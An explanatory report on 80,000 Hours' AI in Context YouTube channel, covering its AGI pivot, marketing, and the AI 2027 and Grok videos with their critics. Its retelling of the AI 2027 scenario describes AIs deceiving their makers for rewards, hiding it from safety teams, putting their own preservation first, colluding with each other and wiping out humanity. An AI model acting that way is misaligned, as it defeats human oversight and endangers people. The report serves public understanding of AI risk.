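# 80,000 Hours' AI in Context channel and its strategy of reaching a mass audience by video

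## Why a careers charity began making videos (to mid-2025)

AI in Context is a YouTube channel about the risks of advanced AI. It was launched on July 9, 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a charity that provides research and support for people who want careers tackling pressing world problems. Aric Floyd was the host and Chana Messinger headed the video team. The channel's first long video dramatised AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month scenario of how AI might come to far surpass people. According to 80,000 Hours, the video has since passed ten million views.

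Until then, people knew the charity mainly for its articles, its very long podcast interviews and its one-to-one advice. It had also spent heavily on advertising to find an audience. In mid-2024, encouraged by some earlier films, it decided to start a video programme. In 2025 it decided to focus on AI, despite objections from many readers, and then cut back its advertising after an internal analysis found that the results cost more than hoped.

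### How the charity finds people

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (80,000 Hours, 2026) argues that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, that ordinary careers advice rarely compares them on this basis, and that advice which does can move people into more useful work. Everything the charity offers is free.

*80,000 Hours review* (80,000 Hours, 2025) describes six programmes that do this work. The website, podcast and video team mostly inform people, while the other three mostly place them in roles. Advisers hold individual calls, headhunters send employers lists of candidates, and the job board carries about 5,000 vacancies a year.

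The programmes form a funnel from first contact with the charity to a changed career, with fewer people at each step. In 2024 the website had 6.6 million visits, 9,444 people applied for advice, and advisers held 1,317 calls. The charity knows of 142 people who found a job or other opening through the job board that year. One person can make many visits, and someone can use the job board without speaking to an adviser, so dividing one figure by another doesn't give a success rate. A YouTube channel is at the wide end of the funnel, far from the career changes the charity cares about.

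### The turn to AGI

AI had ranked first on the charity's list of world problems since 2016, but some programmes reflected that ranking more than others. Advisers already favoured people interested in AI, while the podcast covered many subjects. A long period of interim leadership had also made ambitious plans difficult, until Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024.

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gave three reasons: AGI might arrive soon, people could still influence the laws and norms about it because these were not yet settled, and the charity was well placed to help more people use that opportunity. In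 the copy that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, "soon" meant that AGI by 2030 was plausible. Staff later changed the wording on their own site to "within the next decade", explaining that they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period more than a 50% chance.

80,000 Hours would keep its old articles on other problems online but feature them less prominently. It was very unlikely to publish new ones unless they related to AGI, and its job board would set a higher bar for other roles. Under the 2025 plan, the podcast and the new video programme would explain the main debates about AI and correct misconceptions. 80,000 Hours called the overall strategy a bet that might not pay off.

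Many readers disliked the pivot to AI. The charity belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. In the movement's 2024 survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, so the change affected people working on every other cause. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, one of them, BiologyTranslated, describes leaving clinical medicine to work on pandemics after coming across the site's broad list of problems, and could think of no substitute for it.

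The fullest objection came from a commenter whom staff addressed as Rocky, who wanted the AGI work launched as a sister organisation under a new name. Rocky argued that a small newcomer would find it very hard to rebuild the community trust and search ranking that 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI is five years off, the world needs nuclear and pandemic experts to do their best work now, including those who don't believe the forecasts. A staff member replied that a second website remained possible, but that the charity would still have to decide what to do with its existing staff and with a site that did not convey the urgency they felt. The staff member conceded that a narrower focus might lose the traditional audience and so "might even reduce our impact on AI", though it also offered a chance to reach people the charity had never reached.

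Matt Reardon made a more philosophical version of the complaint in *The soul of EA is in trouble*, arguing that comparing causes was the core of what 80,000 Hours did and that the charity now treated that analysis as finished. Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme, answered that any strategy has to aim at some proxy for the good, and that the charity had replaced its old proxy, career changes in general, with people working to make AGI go well. Koehler said Bowerman had spent weeks considering which risks within AI mattered most, and cited an internal plan for the website to shift readers' awareness of what AI may become, their habit of reasoning about impact, and their career position. But Koehler expected the charity to contribute at least slightly less to the growth of effective altruism.

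The argument continued in October 2026, when Messinger answered another critic. She was writing in a personal capacity, though colleagues had been able to suggest edits. "I think I might die, because we don't have control of AI," she wrote, and she could not be excited about an effective altruism that looked at such facts and failed to act. In her view, 80,000 Hours had an opinion about how to do the most good right now, as it had during more than a decade of publishing a ranked list, but it had not shut out other views of doing good.

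That answers part of the charge. If neutrality means picking causes on the evidence, with no prior loyalty to any of them, then a charity can be neutral and still put nearly everything into one cause. 80,000 Hours still describes itself as cause-neutral in that sense. But BiologyTranslated and Rocky were mostly complaining about the loss of a place that would help people whichever serious problem they chose. In another comment, Messinger basically agreed that the switch was a loss for "cause neutral EA", though she thought it was right for the world. The loss is also partial, since in September 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems.

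Reardon's worry seems harder to dismiss. The charity says it would change course if AI stopped looking like the most pressing problem, and in 2025 it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. But it also said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI. With so little research outside AI, it may be slow to notice if its ranking of problems should change.

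### Buying an audience

From 2023 to mid-2025, the charity spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and on sponsoring other people's YouTube channels. By its own account, this marketing reached hundreds of millions of people, and newsletter subscribers grew from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to about 563,000 at the end of 2024.

Some of the advertising promoted the charity's first serious attempts at film, two explainers of about ten minutes each, one on risks from AI and the other on catastrophic pandemics. The writer and director Phoebe Brooks adapted them from the website's long profiles of those problems and hired contractors to shoot and finish them. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the podcast, narrated them. 80,000 Hours wrote on the forum that the films were for several audiences, from people who had never heard of the problems to people who knew them well and wanted something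 short to send a friend.

Video looked cost-effective. Promoting a film cost about a hundredth as much as promoting an article for each extra engagement hour (an hour one person spends watching, listening or reading). But the articles already existed, while the films had to be made, and including production costs reduced the advantage to about ten to one.

A forum reader named Sasha found the results suspicious because the AI film had 1.1 million views but only about 500 likes and 50 comments. The charity confirmed that it had run many advertisements, and said that far fewer people would have seen the films without them. It added that viewers watched 58.7% of the AI film on average, and a quarter reached the end. Sasha suspected that this average left out the paid traffic. The charity replied that it included advertisements served on YouTube, but that viewing on other advertising platforms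 had been "a lot worse". So the films held the attention of a fair share of the YouTube audience that the charity paid for, though watch time doesn't show whether those viewers later did anything.

In the second quarter of 2025, staff analysed what the advertising had achieved. Results had on average met or beaten expectations, but the advertisements were not attracting "particularly promising users" as cheaply as the charity wanted. 80,000 Hours did not give a cost per user in its review, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the advertising fell. In response to the analysis, the charity cut its marketing budget to about $1 million a year. It had spent about $3 million on marketing in 2024, out of about $10.4 million across the whole organisation. It kept its book giveaway but cut back on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. It planned to put more effort into organic marketing,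 which is content that people find, share or have recommended to them without paid placement, and made video the first priority.

### From films to a video team

An advertiser pays again for each new batch of viewers. With its own channel, the charity pays to make a video, and if YouTube's recommendation system then spreads it, another thousand viewers cost almost nothing. The podcast's results on YouTube were already somewhat encouraging. It switched to a video-first approach in late 2024, and by June 2025 YouTube accounted for 64% of its engagement time, up from 20% in 2024. The charity cautioned that YouTube viewers might be less engaged than its audience elsewhere.

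That caution matters because the 2025 analysis had also criticised the kind of people the advertisements were bringing in. Free viewers remove the expense, but they solve this second problem only if some of them are the promising people the advertisements failed to bring in cheaply. A charity has less control over whom YouTube recommends a video to than over whom it pays to reach. 80,000 Hours had itself said, when defending its advertisements to Sasha, that organic growth is hard to predict, favours popular and exciting topics, and rewards regular uploads, which the charity was not then ready to commit to.

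It made that commitment in mid-2024, when it decided to start a video programme. 80,000 Hours says it did so because its earlier films had succeeded and audiences were generally moving from text to video. The analysis of paid marketing came about a year later, so it cannot have prompted the decision. It did remove much of the case for the main alternative, but by then the new team already existed. By May 2026, the charity's marketing was again both organic and paid.

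Messinger began as head of video in February 2025, and Floyd joined the team. In April Messinger advertised for a contractor to edit short videos, and welcomed people who had never edited before. Messinger and Floyd also appeared on Computerphile, an established YouTube channel about computing. The team was still small in September 2025, when *What’s going on in video in AI Safety these days?* listed it as two full-time people plus contractors.

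The earlier films had a narrator but no host. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Messinger (2025) describes the new work as "longform, cinematic, personality-driven content about AI risks". Floyd was the host, although in mid-2025 the charity had not decided whether he would remain the only one.

### Three aims

In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd told forum readers that the channel would "inform, entertain, and energize". Those words describe what happens to viewers during a video. In its review, 80,000 Hours named three aims for what should happen afterwards: some viewers should change careers, ideas about AI risk should gain in status, and people should feel moved to act. A team would make different videos and measure different things depending on which of these aims it pursued alone.

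80,000 Hours has traditionally tried to change people's careers, and its success depends on a small number of people. It targets English speakers, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and open to its way of reasoning, and it assumes that in the most important fields a small share of people have most of the impact. A video that drew fifty thousand engineers and civil servants, ten of whom moved into AI safety, would serve this aim far better than one that drew ten million viewers, none of whom changed jobs. The right measure for this aim is the number of career moves that would not have happened without the video, weighted by how much each matters. These moves come late, often after a person has also read articles and spoken to an adviser, so somebody has to decide how much credit the video deserves.

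An idea gains status when people can raise it at work, in a newspaper or in a parliament without looking foolish. The useful viewers for this aim include journalists, officials, academics and other video makers, few of whom will ever apply for a job in AI safety, and the wider public, whose reactions they watch. Success would show in opinion surveys taken before and after, or in how respected people talk about the subject. A high view count helps, but a video that millions watched and most thought silly would lower the idea's status.

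The remaining aim concerns people who will stay in their present jobs. Writing for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people cannot switch to working on AI full time, but can still have influence because politicians fear public opinion. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, Wiblin writes, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. A mass audience suits this aim well, particularly one made up of voters. Success would be measured by letters to representatives, donations, hours volunteered, and how high AI ranks among voters' concerns.

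The aims conflict most directly in a video's call to action. A link to the job board helps the few viewers who might change careers but offers little to everyone else, while a request to write to a politician gives most viewers something to do but offers little to potential career changers. Tone is also a problem, because a script frightening enough to get millions of people to write letters might put off the officials who need to take the ideas seriously.

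80,000 Hours had not chosen among these when the channel opened. Its review, published soon after the launch, gives the first video's views and the channel's subscriber count, but says the charity had not yet decide​d which metrics to prioritize for video. It therefore also had no tested theory of change, a step-by-step account of how an activity leads to the intended result. After the launch, Messinger called the lack of an end metric the team's biggest open question. She added that they were not yet focusing on the right target audience, because they first wanted to find out whether they could make good videos at all.

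## The AI 2027 video, its audience and its critics (from July 2025)

The team based its first long video on AI 2027, a story already well known among people who follow AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean had published it three months earlier, in April 2025, for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Kokotajlo founded the group after publicly breaking with his employer, OpenAI. In 2021 he had written a forecast of AI's progress up to 2026, and Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it now read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". As Kokotajlo's co-author, Alexander was hardly a neutral judge, but OpenAI had hired Kokotajlo a year after the forecast appeared.

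### The scenario and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. By 2026 a model named Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster. China starts a national push to catch up, and in February 2027 Chinese operatives steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Agent-3 programs better than people, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-3 has also learned that deceiving users earns it rewards. The safety team sees less deception and thinks its methods are working, but Agent-3 has become better at hiding it.

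Agent-4 is then better than people at AI research and runs at 50 times human speed. It is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is working against them, a whistleblower leaks the news, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 with China close behind.

The scenario has two endings, depending on that vote. In the Race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that puts its own preservation first, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that suits them both, and AI eventually wipes out humanity because people are in the way, not out of malice. In the Slowdown ending, the committee stops Agent-4, goes back to older systems and builds more transparent ones. By 2028 it has an AI that is smarter than people and shares their goals. Fusion power and a universal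 basic income follow, but fewer than twelve people control most of the Earth's resources.

AI 2027 is a forecast in a limited sense, because its authors took the year in the title seriously but thought it was probably too early. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). The review stressed the difference between the mode, which is the single most likely year for an event, and the median, which is the date the event is as likely as not to have happened by. The median can fall years after the mode. As far as the reviewer could tell, nobody associated with AI 2027 expected things to go as fast as in the story. Lifland's median for an AI that outdoes human programmers was 2030.

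### Thirty-four minutes

In *We're not ready for superintelligence*, Floyd (2025) tells the story to camera. He opens with the claim in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI will matter more than the industrial revolution, then mentions Kokotajlo's record and the possibility of human extinction. He briefly describes AI in the summer of 2025, and explains that most AI products are narrow tools like a calculator or Google Maps and that only a few companies can afford to pursue AGI. The scenario starts just before the four-minute mark and runs for more than 22 minutes.

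The Race ending lasts four minutes and the Slowdown ending less than two and a half, according to the chapter list reproduced in Video Highlight's machine-made summary, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. Four sidebars interrupt the story to explain ideas. In one, Floyd uses the early spread of COVID-19 to explain how a self-reinforcing process can look slow and then suddenly become fast. In the longest, he explains how misalignment could arise by comparing an AI to a company that pursues profit without clear limits and ends up breaking the law.

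Phoebe Brooks, who had made the charity's earlier films, directed and produced the video and wrote it with Floyd, a former actor. They shot it in a studio with a look Messinger called cinematic, and included interviews with Kokotajlo and other experts.

At 26:30 Floyd stops telling the story and assesses it. He doubts that events will follow this exact path, says full automation may take until 2031 or later, and questions whether aligning an AI would be as easy as it is in the Slowdown ending. But he argues that the forces behind the story already exist. He asks viewers to learn about AI, stay sceptical, talk to the people around them, and press for transparency while the public still has the power to demand it. The video's description links to the charity's job board, a two-hour course, and a tool for writing to American or British representatives in a minute. The team later put an open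 letter at the top, calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Together these links serve all three of the team's aims. The job board soon caused a separate dispute.

### Does a story need less trust?

Messinger and Floyd wanted a first video that a wide audience would have reason to watch without knowing the channel or trusting its views. They thought a video about why AI might pose an existential risk "might depend more on pre-existing trust to succeed". They hoped to convey that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, might largely determine how the coming decades go, and is not on track to go well.

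A forum reader had the opposite intuition, arguing that specific predictions require more trust in the presenter than an abstract model whose author states the assumptions and the alternatives.

The two sides probably had different kinds of trust in mind. A viewer needs very little trust to keep watching a thriller, and the view count is consistent with what Messinger and Floyd said about that. It doesn't prove them right, since the channel had not made an equally polished video of the other kind to compare. Believing the thriller takes more trust. A story that contains a theft in February, a six-to-four vote and a treaty is less probable than any one of those events, and a viewer who cannot check the forecasters' reasoning has to take their word for it. The forum reader therefore seems right about anyone who takes the video as a prediction. The four ideas need much less trust, because most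 of them could still be true if every event in the plot turned out wrong. The exception is "It might come soon", because many viewers will have got their idea of "soon" from the scenario's title.

Settling the question would require showing similar groups of people either the story or an equally well-made argument, and asking what they believed before and after. Without such a study, there are only anecdotes. A reader on the forum LessWrong had already read AI 2027 but felt more emotion watching the video. Another person had avoided the scenario to protect their mental health but found the video approachable, partly because of Floyd's manner. A third showed it to people they knew, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom.

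### What the numbers can show

The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 178,000 on its third day and nearly two million after a week. It had 5.1 million in the charity's 2025 review, 8.9 million in December 2025, and over ten million in early 2026. Messinger wrote in December that views had "very much tailed off", so most of the audience came in the first few months.

A view is one play of the video, whether or not the person finished it. Repeat plays count too, so ten million views means fewer than ten million people. View counts also don't show who watched, and Messinger acknowledged in December that the team lacked good data on that or on whether the video changed anyone's behaviour.

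About 197,000 people had subscribed to the channel through the video by then, roughly one for every 45 views. Subscribing is free, but it shows that a viewer wanted more videos like it, and the new subscribers gave the channel an audience for its next release.

The video also had about 363,000 likes, or 4% of views, about ninety times the rate for the charity's heavily advertised earlier film on AI. That is decent evidence that people chose to watch this one. Of those who pressed "like" or "dislike", 97.3% pressed "like", but this is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because somebody who finds a video silly will usually just close it.

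Viewers watched 29% of the video on average, or about ten minutes. At that point Agent-2 has only recently been stolen, Agent-3 has not yet deceived anyone, and the committee has not met. Floyd doesn't raise his doubts about the scenario until 26.5 minutes in. Some people watch everything and many leave at once, but with an average of ten minutes, no more than about 37% of views can have lasted 26.5 minutes. Unless viewers skipped ahead, the rest ended before Floyd said what he thought was wrong with the story.

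That is a decent result for a long YouTube video. Ten minutes is about the length of the earlier AI film. But it is relevant to what the critics said.

### The critics

Matt Reardon, who objected to the charity's turn to AI, also wrote a critique of the video. According to Messinger, his main complaint was that the video didn't make an argument. Reardon once worked on the charity's advising team, and Messinger is a regular on Reardon's podcast, *Expected Volume*. In a later forum comment, Reardon called himself a "sometimes-helper and sometimes-hater" of the videos. He thought the channel's second video did better.

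Taken literally, the complaint goes too far. The sidebars on feedback loops and misalignment contain brief arguments, and Floyd also mentions real AI systems that have deceived people to earn rewards. But the four sidebars take up less than five of the video's 34 minutes. In the rest of the scenario, one event follows another without an argument whose premises a sceptical viewer could reject. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post that criticises AI 2027 among other works, grants that narratives may help people understand evidence but warns that they "can be twisted to fit any purpose". The Race ending shows how a catastrophe could happen, but whether one is likely depends on the forecast behind it, and the video's main support for that forecast is the forecasters' records.

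Another forum commenter criticised that forecast and said the video left out caveats that anyone discussing AI 2027 ought to emphasise. According to the commenter, AI 2027's conclusions rest on its authors' guesses, and the structure of its model largely determines the result, whatever data goes in. The commenter also said that the model extrapolates from measurements by METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, and that METR itself has pointed out the limits of those measurements.

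The point about structure needs a little arithmetic. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of human work) that it can complete with a given reliability. In one of the authors' two methods, they gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.05, then 3.65, and so on, and all the doublings together take

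4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A computational physicist worked this out from the published code in mid-2025, and described an experiment by a Reddit user who had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman programmer, although the median moved to 2035. So the commenter had a point, at least about this part of the model. Lifland, one of the authors, checked the physicist's article for errors, agreed with some of it and promised changes.

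The video did include some doubts. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* told newsletter readers that the video "highlights some criticisms and counterarguments", and the video's description links to an update of the model and to Kokotajlo's announcement that his median had moved to 2028. But those doubts are mostly about dates and how hard alignment is. No chapter covers how the authors arrived at their forecast, and most views ended before the doubts began.

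The same commenter objected that the video implied agreement among experts. Video Highlight paraphrases Floyd as saying that experts disagree about when a wild future will arrive, not whether it will. The commenter countered with a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale to AGI. In a survey from late 2023, researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than in AI 2027. The commenter also named two winners of computing's Turing Award, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who reject the AI safety community's view of the danger.

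The 76% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can doubt that present methods will be enough and still expect new ones soon. The 2023 survey is also old, given how far AI has come since. Still, Floyd was describing expert opinion as it stood in July 2025, and a viewer with no other knowledge of the field wouldn't have learned from his line that experts disagreed a good deal.

YouTube commenters accused the video of fear-mongering, and some said that language models are "prediction tools" that could never reach superintelligence. A sympathetic forum reader worried more that it would cause despair. The reader compared it to climate campaigns that tell people they will all die by 2030, and noted that many students watching would not graduate until after 2027. They wanted later videos to give viewers concrete things to do. The links under the video partly address this concern.

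Viewers also disliked the framing of the United States against China. Critics of the scenario itself had made the same complaint earlier. Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027, and when an interviewer asked about pausing AI, he replied that he didn't know, since China might not pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* treats this as proof that the scenario had "failed completely" to make such people take a pause seriously, though one politician's answer can't prove that much. In the story, fear of China persuades the committee to make its fatal mistake, so the scenario hardly recommends a race. But a viewer who stops after ten minutes sees China steal an American AI without seeing where the race leads.

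### How the forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project has graded itself twice. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but they preferred the lower figure because the average gives heavy weight to computing power.

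The accuracy of AI 2027's detailed predictions was mixed. It predicted a score of 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most. AI was helping a lot with programming but less with the rest of AI research.

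That last finding partly supports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he had doubted that the clumsy agents of mid-2025 could become great at research within six months, and argued that the scenario ignored the field's long history of broken promises. AI 2027's authors had also grown more cautious. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

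AI progress in 2026 has supported the forecasters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at 75%, AI would be able to take over programming entirely in mid-2027. They called the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", "very on-point". In surveys of staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company, the estimate of how much AI sped up programming rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. People tend to overestimate such gains, and METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, in a study that it thought was biased downward. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

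He also guessed that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that a speed-up of about 20 times would mean full automation. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The authors' fuller model is more complicated because AI also speeds up its own development. All of their dates now assume that nobody deliberately slows things down.

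The update also amounts to a partial concession to the physicist. It says that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", especially because people disagree so much about the shape of the curve, and it now gives more weight to the speed-up in programming. Because the update is a self-assessment, the outside review published by Second Thoughts is a useful check. In a reply there, a co-author of the update noted that revenue was further ahead of the predictions than it had been in February.

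The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China brings its AI companies together and makes computing power a priority, but the authors wrote in August that this did not seem to have happened. "China Wakes Up" is also the title of a chapter in the video, and it takes up nearly three of the ten minutes that the average viewer watched. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months was more accurate, as one analysis put the gap at around four.

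The past year's evidence counts against the commenters who said that language models could never get far, and anyone who took 2027 as the date for superintelligence probably expected it at least a year too early. AI 2027's largest error was predicting that AI would matter much more to ordinary people by now. The survey its authors chose as their measure shows no increase, though they suspect that they picked the wrong survey.

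## A second video and the first estimates of value (September to December 2025)

Two months after the AI 2027 video, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) tried to estimate what it and its rivals had achieved per dollar in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen works at Manifund, a charitable funding platform that has paid for videos on AI safety, and Abramovitch awards grants through it. Global health and animal charities often publish estimates of how much good they do for their money. Abramovitch complained that people in AI safety hardly ever do. He started with YouTube because the numbers were the easiest to get.

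### The price of a viewer's minute

The unit they proposed was the quality-adjusted viewer minute, a minute of viewing multiplied by three weights:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided by cost, counting unpaid work at a market salary and subtracting any advertising income. They used viewing data when a creator sent it, and otherwise generally assumed that the average view covered 33% of the video. Floyd sent them both costs and viewing data for AI in Context.

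Qa is the value of the audience, set at 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world. Abramovitch suggested it might reach a billion if the only viewer were the president of the United States. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how important it is and how well viewers take it in. An average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety, scores 1. A video scores 0.5 if the assessor would swap two minutes of it for one minute of Miles. Qm measures how much the assessor likes the message, from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers, and cares half as much about pausing AI, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause.

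Good channels delivered roughly 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. At the average world income of about $6 an hour, a dollar would buy ten minutes of a person's time. It would also buy about eight minutes of promoted viewing on YouTube. A Super Bowl advertisement also gets about eight minutes per dollar, or 24 after tripling for a mostly American audience. The ten and the eight are raw minutes, so they aren't directly comparable with the channels' much larger weighted figures.

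Chen wrote that AI in Context's video scored strongly even though it cost over $100,000, where others spent $10,000 to $20,000. He would have guessed that cheap videos give the best value. By a rough reconstruction, the video had about 36 views per dollar, which at ten minutes a view is about 350 minutes per dollar before weighting. Abramovitch gave the channel 0.5 for fidelity and every channel at least 2 for audience. If its audience weight was 2, the two weights cancel out, so an assessor who fully shared the message would get a score of about 350, and one who valued it half as much would get about 175. The score counted only the views so far, and by December the video had nearly twice as many for almost no further spending.

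### What the critics disputed

Much of the discussion was about the weights. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, found that his long YouTube interviews had a combined weight of 0.2. He put them at 2.7 and pointed out that one of his most watched was an interview with Miles himself. He first gave his TikTok clips a weight of 2, then halved it after a commenter doubted that anyone scrolling through TikTok takes in so much. Abramovitch and Chen had expected disagreement and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values. Since two people can set weights that differ more than thirteenfold, a ranking of weighted minutes depends a great deal on who sets them.

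Some of the raw data was wrong as well. Trazzi said the estimate of his TikTok viewing time was too low by a factor of ten. Miles said the spreadsheet overstated his funding and left out his videos for Computerphile, which account for most of his viewing time. By his account, these errors understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least twelve. The figures for AI in Context were more reliable because they came from the team.

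Jeff Kaufman questioned whether value rises in proportion to viewing time. He thought he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, even though the longer video would produce more viewer minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch answered that people rarely act on a one-minute clip. Michael Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less than the first, so he recalculated the table by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips then came first with 217, and AI in Context came second with 36. When he combined views and minutes using their geometric mean, AI in Context came first. The channel's high rankings rested on a single video.

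A deeper objection is that watching a video changes nothing by itself. A commenter named Lucia listed the steps from money to a video, an audience, changed attitudes, changed behaviour and lower risk, and noted that the formula mostly covers the early ones. Another reader compared it to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. Trazzi gave the example of a small channel called Siliconversations, whose video entirely about emailing politicians led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. As far as he knew, a collaboration between two larger organisations had 1.4 million views and produced many fewer emails. Viewer minutes would rank the collaboration higher, even though it apparently led to fewer emails.

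Surveys can measure changes in viewers' opinions as well as viewing. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, commented on the post that it surveys people who have seen its media work. He said that on average 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change persisted. Percy, a director of interactive video, recommended asking viewers questions as they watch. In his own workshops, the share of people who rated the AI revolution as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40% by the end. Percy was promoting his own product, and people gave their final answers just after finishing it. Still, AI in Context had no comparable figure for any of its videos.

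One hit is also weak evidence of how the next video will do. Messinger agreed in the comments and said viewers should expect "a lot of regression to the mean", because a result that is partly due to luck is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Another commenter, Nick Laing, said that if the team could keep making videos even a tenth as good for $100,000 each, he would probably rather fund them than Rational Animations, an animation channel that had spent over $4 million.

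### The MechaHitler video

The team's next release was *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, on October 2, 2025. Earlier that year Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had suddenly begun posting Nazi and sexually harassing messages on Twitter and calling itself "MechaHitler". Floyd explains how a mistake in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, caused this. He says the faulty prompt was surprisingly close to the intended one. He then discusses xAI's safety record and Musk's shift from leading advocate of caution to a more mixed position. The team used the story to discuss loss of control, concentrated power and competition between AI companies.

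80,000 Hours presented the video in its launch post as a test of three hypotheses: that high production value makes a video stand out on YouTube, that a story helps people settle in, and that 35 to 40 minutes is a good length. It also hoped to learn whether the team could write its own story, since experts and Scott Alexander had written the one in the previous video, and whether the new video had the right depth and the right mix of serious and funny. If the video did well, the team would look for ways to make more videos faster, and might grow or start a second channel. If not, it would work out what had gone wrong and try again. 80,000 Hours did not say in the post how many views would count as doing well.

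The video had 2.7 million views by late December, 30% as many as the AI 2027 video, and later passed three million. That easily clears Laing's bar, at least for views. Messinger concluded that the first success was "not just a flash in the pan", which seems fair, since the team had shown that it could find a story, write it and draw a large audience. The channel already had more than 150,000 subscribers this time, though, while the AI 2027 video had begun with almost none. By early 2026 the charity had doubled the video team to four people, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026).

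The second video was a much weaker test of the three hypotheses, because both videos were polished, told a story and were about the same length. A flop would have raised doubts about all three, and a success couldn't show which of them had mattered.

It is also unclear whether people watched for longer. Messinger reported that the average view covered 35% of the video, up from 29%, and a reader calculated that this was about 13.5 minutes, up from ten. But she also reported a total of 419,000 hours watched, which works out to 9.3 minutes for each of the 2.7 million views, almost the same as for the AI 2027 video. Either one of the published figures must be wrong or YouTube counts them differently. The likes are better evidence that viewers enjoyed the video, at 5.7% of views, up from 4%.

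Commenters disagreed about the video's treatment of Musk. Some thought it was too soft on him, perhaps for legal reasons, and rejected its suggestion that nobody had intended Grok to behave that way. Others thought it was too hard on him and called it political or "woke". Messinger took the balance as a sign that the team had handled a tricky subject well, and noticed that very few people seemed angry. Complaints from both sides suggest that the video hadn't attracted only Musk's opponents, which matters to a channel that wants a broad audience, though they don't prove that it was accurate.

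Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to watch the video twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone. He hadn't promoted anyone else's channel there in the previous year. Messinger saw no clear effect on views. She guessed that the promotion had brought in subscribers, since many people commented that they had come from Green, but the subscriber graph showed no obvious bump either. The AI 2027 video, by then three months old, still got more views than the MechaHitler video on most days. People had also shared it more, with 4% of its traffic coming from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the newer video.

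### How the team makes a video

Messinger published her retrospective on both videos on Christmas Eve. The AI 2027 video took about nine weeks to make and the MechaHitler video about eleven. After a rest, the team spends a week or more choosing a topic from the dozens in a running document. It looks for stories that can help explain a technical point. For each candidate, it sketches a title, an opening and the arguments for and against.

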